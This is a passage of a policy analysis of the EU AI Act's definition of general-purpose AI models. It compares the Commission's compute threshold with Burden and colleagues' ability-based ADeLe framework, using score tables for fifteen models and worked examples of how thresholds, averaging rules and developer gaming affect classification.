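But compute measures how much training a model had, not how varied the training was. The hypothetical transcription and chess models were each trained with ten times the threshold amount of compute. The test excludes the chess model only because of its type of output and doesn't exclude the transcription model. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

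The count also leaves out some sources of ability. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the guidelines don't include the compute that trained the larger model. A small model could therefore gain much of a large model's breadth and stay below 10²³ FLOP. Tools that a developer adds later, such as web search, don't count either, although they can raise a model's scores in several domains.

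A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every year. A model that took 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²² in 2028, so a developer could build an equally general model well below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper computing would let more companies train narrow models above it. Both kinds of exception would become more common, and companies would have to rely more on the judgement of breadth, which nobody has defined.

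Direct measurement would test breadth itself, but the Commission would have to defend every choice behind the score against companies disadvantaged by the result. Testing is also expensive for small developers. These are good reasons not to require a full domain profile from every developer.

Those reasons do less to justify having no measure for the exceptions. The European Commission could keep compute as a first check and publish a short list of domains, with a competence threshold for each. The list would be used only when a company or the Commission disputes the compute result. The guidelines leave this option open. In a footnote, the Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in the future "if deemed appropriate", and it promises to keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply fairly easily. Burden and colleagues' framework is one candidate.

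### The definition in late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but appears to have left the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds definitions of small and medium-sized companies and of slightly larger ones called small mid-caps. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, covers the other main changes, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, and mentions no change to the general-purpose definition.

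There is no sign of a revised threshold either. Mayer Brown still gave the figure as 10²³ FLOP on 30 July 2026. It dates the guidelines to 2026, although the Commission published them on 18 July 2025. That could suggest a new version, but the test it describes is the same. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines without new legislation. They aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A company could therefore ask the court to decide what "a wide range of distinct tasks" means.

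The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, the office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI.

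The requests went to more than 30 companies (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*) and concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These companies' main models are plainly general, so the requests are little guide to how the Commission would treat a borderline case.

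The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, also sets detailed rules for the Commission to test models itself. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) and source code, and appoint independent experts. In principle, those experts could measure how many domains a model handles competently. But the rules cover evaluations of general-purpose AI models, so a company might object that the Commission can't use them to find out whether a model is general-purpose.

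For now, the system depends largely on what companies report about themselves. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. Verified compute figures would show whether a model is above 10²³ FLOP, but not whether a speech model that transcribes, translates and summarises can do enough different things to count as general.

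## Classifying fifteen models under a proposed EU framework

Burden and colleagues propose to settle such cases by testing the model. Their framework turns the Act's definition into a procedure with a yes-or-no result, and they try it on fifteen language models. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre released the work in October 2025 as one of six external studies, which don't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

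The framework covers only whether a model has "significant generality" and competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks". For simplicity, Burden and colleagues treat any model that meets both conditions as general-purpose. They leave aside whether other developers can build the model into their own systems and whether its developer uses it only for research.

### The procedure

The evaluator works through four steps:

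1. Specify the model, the formats it works in (such as text or audio) and any tools it may use.
2. Exclude models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks.
3. Test the remaining models in four domains and give each domain a score.
4. Combine the scores and compare the result with a threshold.

The framework leaves it to policymakers to decide which tools to allow, although that choice can change the verdict.

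Excluding models that can't take instructions resolves several of the Commission's difficult examples. This rule excludes a transcription model because users can't ask it to do anything except transcribe, so nobody has to decide whether its hundred languages are one task or a hundred. A speech model that also translates and summarises on request would go on to the tests.

Instructions can be written, spoken or given as worked examples. OpenAI's Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 are borderline because OpenAI didn't train them to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues report that the two models often repeat a prompt instead of solving the problem in it. Burden and colleagues score both models anyway, and both do so badly that excluding them would change nothing.

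Burden and colleagues recommend testing models with ADeLe, which scores a model by the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. A shorter version with 6,179 questions instead of 16,108 gives nearly the same scores, but Zhou and colleagues advise using all the questions for final results.

ADeLe's questions are all text, which makes it hard to use for assessing image generators. The Commission counts many text-to-image models as general-purpose. Under the framework, such a model would have to demonstrate abilities like logical reasoning through pictures, which would require new tests.

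Burden and colleagues also want to check the scores by using ADeLe's demand levels to predict which new questions a model will get right. They write that these predictions routinely reach an AUROC of 0.85 or higher, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the predictions reach 0.85 for only five of the fifteen models on new questions from familiar tasks, and for none of them on unseen benchmarks.

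### From fourteen abilities to four domains

Burden and colleagues start from a 2021 list of 14 abilities relevant to AI and keep four:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They drop memory, vision, hearing, sensorimotor interaction, planning, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, mind modelling (working out what others think) and metacognition. They prefer a shorter list because it means less work for developers and because they don't think a general-purpose model has to master all 14. They describe the four as a minimum set, but acknowledge that "a different selection may be defensible".

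The available tests may also have influenced the choice. The project page *ADeLe v1.0* lists scales for only seven of the 14 abilities, so seven of the ten abilities that Burden and colleagues dropped had no ADeLe test. They also dropped metacognition, mind modelling and spatial reasoning, which did have tests.

None of the four domains measures knowledge, although ADeLe has five knowledge scales. Romero and colleagues find that, once the scales are made comparable, current AI models do better relative to people on knowledge than on other abilities.

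Two of the four domains have two parts each. The comprehension and expression domain consists of verbal comprehension and verbal expression, and the reasoning domain consists of logical and quantitative reasoning. Each model therefore has six scores, and Burden and colleagues don't say whether their averages weight the six scores equally or the four domains equally.

| | Four domains count equally | Six scores count equally |
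|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Conceptualisation | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Suppose a model's scores are 3.6 for attention, 3.7 for conceptualisation, 4.0 and 4.0 for language, and 4.5 and 4.5 for reasoning. Its average is 4.05 if the six scores are weighted equally, but 3.95 if the four domains are. With a threshold of 4.0, whether the AI Act's duties apply would depend only on which weighting is used.

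### The results

The table shows each model's average ability, from highest to lowest. The last column gives the highest of four thresholds (3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5) that the model passes. That threshold is the same for all three means.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
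| DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | None |
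| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 | None |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 | None |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | None |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | None |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | None |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | None |

Eight models pass at 3.0 and the same eight at 3.5. Four pass at 4.0, and only o1 passes at 4.5.

Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a threshold, but they write that 4.0 fits regulators' expectations and seems to capture the models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o scores below 4.0 on all three means, so that threshold would exclude it. By these scores, it passes at 3.75, the next lower threshold in their chart of verdicts.

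The same threshold would include DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate the company's much larger R1. This model seems unlikely to be more general than GPT-4o, which answered 71% of all ADeLe's questions correctly, compared with 70% for the distilled model. As with Models A and B, the ranking depends on which domains count. The four domains include logical and quantitative reasoning, where the distilled model's step-by-step answers help, but leave out knowledge, where small models are weaker. GPT-4o can also process images and sound, which a text test doesn't measure.

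A more basic problem is that the framework measures capability rather than generality. It averages the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve in each domain. GPT-3.5 Turbo can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions on almost any subject, but it scores 2.30 and fails at every threshold from 3.0 upwards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes generality from capability, so a model need not be among the most advanced to count as general-purpose.

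Some minimum ability is still necessary, because the Act requires a model to perform its tasks "competently". But 4.0 is a very high standard for competence, since by ADeLe's rule of thumb about 3 people in 10,000 can solve a level 4 question. Burden and colleagues recommend converting the scales to human success rates, and mention "a human-normed score of 50%" as a possible threshold. If that means questions that half of all people can solve, the threshold would be below level 1 by the same rule, and every model except Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 scores well above it.

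They demonstrate the conversion on six tasks, including addition and anagrams, by sorting questions according to how many people solved them. The scores in the table are unconverted ADeLe levels, so they don't show how the fifteen models would compare with a human standard.

### Why the choice of mean hardly matters

The three means are close because each model's domain scores are close to one another. When scores don't vary much, the gap between two of the means is approximately

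arithmetic mean − harmonic mean ≈ (standard deviation)² / arithmetic mean

GPT-4o's harmonic mean is 0.06 below its arithmetic mean, so its domain scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5 levels. For o1, the gap is 0.14 and the standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. Both gaps are small relative to the models' scores of about 4 and 5. Babbage-002's scores are much more uneven for its level, with a harmonic mean a quarter below the arithmetic mean, but it fails under either mean.

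Burden and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean is a reasonable choice because it is the simplest and gives nearly the same results as the other means. That is true at the thresholds they use, which are 0.25 apart, but the means sometimes disagree at thresholds in between. At a threshold of 3.85, for example, GPT-4o would pass on the arithmetic and geometric means but fail on the harmonic mean. For about a fifth of all possible thresholds between 3.0 and 4.5, one of the fifteen models passes on the arithmetic mean but fails on the harmonic mean.

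The choice of domains also explains much of the evenness of the profiles. All four domains rely heavily on language, and their tests share questions. Under ADeLe's rule for discarding questions, a question at level 4 for both conceptualisation and logical reasoning counts towards both scores. Such overlap is probably common, because Zhou and colleagues find that questions demanding a lot of conceptualisation tend to demand a lot of logical reasoning too.

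Adding a less closely related domain would make the choice of mean matter much more. Suppose a text-only model scores 4.13 in each of the four domains and 0.5 in vision. Its arithmetic mean over the five domains is 3.40, its geometric mean is 2.71 and its harmonic mean is 1.68. With a threshold of 3.0, the model would count as general-purpose only on the arithmetic mean. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage had a similar effect on its coherence score.

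### Counting domains instead

The framework's other option is to set a threshold for each domain and count how many domains a model passes. Burden and colleagues suggest that passing three out of four might be enough, because even the best models have occasional weaknesses. They find that small changes in the required number can change the status of several models.

At a threshold of 4.0, at least five of the fifteen models count as general-purpose if passing one domain is enough, but at most three do if a model has to pass every domain. These bounds follow from the published means and the spread of the scores. GPT-4o averages 3.90, but its scores are too spread out for all of them to be below 4.0, so it passes in at least one domain. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model averages 4.13, but its scores are too spread out for all of them to reach 4.0, so it fails in at least one.

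"Three out of four" is also ambiguous because two of the domains have two scores each. Consider a model with these invented scores:

| Attention | Verbal comprehension | Verbal expression | Conceptualisation | Logical reasoning | Quantitative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

This model is competent in two of the four domains if it has to pass both parts of a domain, three if the evaluator averages the parts, and all four if passing one part is enough. Burden and colleagues avoid the question in their experiment by counting the six scores separately, and the model passes four of them. A regulator would have to choose one of these rules before using the framework.

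### Comparison with the compute test

The Commission's test is whether a developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train the model. Zhou and colleagues list parameter counts for eleven of the fifteen models, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini or o1. The Commission approximates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so one can calculate from a model's parameter count how much training data would take it past the threshold.

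| Model | Training tokens needed to reach 10²³ FLOP | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002, 175 billion parameters | 95 billion | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 1.5 trillion | 2.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 185 billion | 3.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 41 billion | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.13 |

These are modest amounts of data, since even the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's annex was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. All five models in the table therefore probably exceed the compute threshold. Because they also generate text, the Commission would presume that they are general-purpose. Under the framework, Davinci-002 and the 11-billion-parameter Llama would fail at every threshold from 3.0 upwards, and the two larger Llamas would fail at 4.0. At those thresholds, the framework would exempt the developers of these models, even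 though the compute test covers them.

Compute also predicts these ability scores poorly. The distilled model with 7 billion parameters scores 3.68, almost the same as the Llama with 405 billion. Within the Llama family, scores rise by a full level from 11 billion to 90 billion parameters, but by only 0.10 from 90 billion to 405 billion.

Burden and colleagues plot ability against training compute, but the compute axis runs only from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. A 405-billion-parameter model would reach 10²² FLOP after training on about 4 billion tokens, which is implausibly little data. The axis appears to be wrong by several orders of magnitude, so readers can't use the plot to check which models pass the Commission's test.

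DeepSeek made the distilled models by training existing Qwen models further. If they legally count as modified versions of Qwen rather than new models, the duties might stay with Qwen's developer. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes deciding whether a modified model is new by looking at changes in its behaviour, instead of using the Commission's one-third rule for compute.

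### Gaming the threshold

Burden and colleagues acknowledge that developers could exploit small changes in performance near a threshold. Here the main temptation is to score low.

Suppose a model could score 5.0 in all four domains, but its developer trains it to do badly in one, where it then scores 1.0.

| Rule, with a threshold of 4.0 | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.00 | Yes, just |
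| Geometric mean | 3.34 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 2.50 | No |
| At least three domains | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| All domains | 3 of 4 | No |

Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to regulators who want to be more cautious about calling a model general-purpose. But the table shows that with either of these means, a developer can escape the duties by lowering the model's score in a single domain. A regulator worried about evasion should prefer the arithmetic mean or the three-domain rule.

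The verbal expression score would be the easiest to distort. According to a chart by the ADeLe Team, it depends on only 290 questions, compared with 3,286 for logical reasoning, and one of its five difficulty levels has a single question. If DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model scored one level lower for verbal expression, its average across six equally weighted scores would fall from 4.13 to 3.96, below the framework's threshold. With four equally weighted domains, its average would be 4.005, still above the threshold.

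Even an honest developer's model could be misclassified by chance, especially when its score depends on so few questions. The framework gives no margins of error for its averages. A regulator could calculate them and retest any model whose margin includes the threshold.

### Thresholds that age

Burden and colleagues wanted a method that would stay relevant for about two years. All fifteen models date from early 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the best models ADeLe scores above 5, which would clear any of the thresholds between 3.0 and 4.5.

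This matters less than it would for a ranking, because the category is supposed to include all general-purpose models, not just the best, so it is fine if every leading model passes. The change will be more noticeable among small models. A 14-billion-parameter model already passed at 4.0 in early 2025, and as training methods improve, a fixed threshold will bring in smaller models and probably smaller companies.

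Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating the threshold periodically to reflect new models' performance and changing policy aims. But if the threshold rises with the best models, an older model can lose its general-purpose classification even though its capabilities haven't changed. A moving threshold would make sense for a category such as "most advanced models", which the Act handles separately. For general-purpose models, it seems better to tie the threshold to a fixed human standard and change it only if that standard turns out to be wrong.

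The tests will need updating in any case. Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the present scales and adding a second set of rubrics for the hardest questions, which would split the current "5 or above" rating into levels 5 to 10. Old scores below 5 would stay comparable with new ones.

### Reception since 2025

A version of the framework appears in the 2025 programme of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, as *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites the original study. There is no sign that the Commission has adopted the framework. The Joint Research Centre says that the expert group behind the six studies informed the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, but those guidelines use compute instead.

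The ADeLe Team, some of whom also wrote the framework, said in 2026 that the initial choice of abilities is "not that relevant", provided that evaluators use real results to find out which ones predict a model's performance. That may be true for prediction, but it doesn't apply to a legal classification, where adding knowledge or vision to the list could change which companies have duties.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a biological model that works with proteins and doesn't fit the four domains at all. The paper notes that the Act doesn't say whether generality within a single field is enough, and argues that recital 98, with its emphasis on size and training data, might allow ESM3 to count as general-purpose. ESM3 would almost certainly fail under Burden and colleagues' framework because it can't answer questions that test verbal comprehension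 or logical reasoning, but it might still perform many distinct tasks within biology, some of them dangerous.
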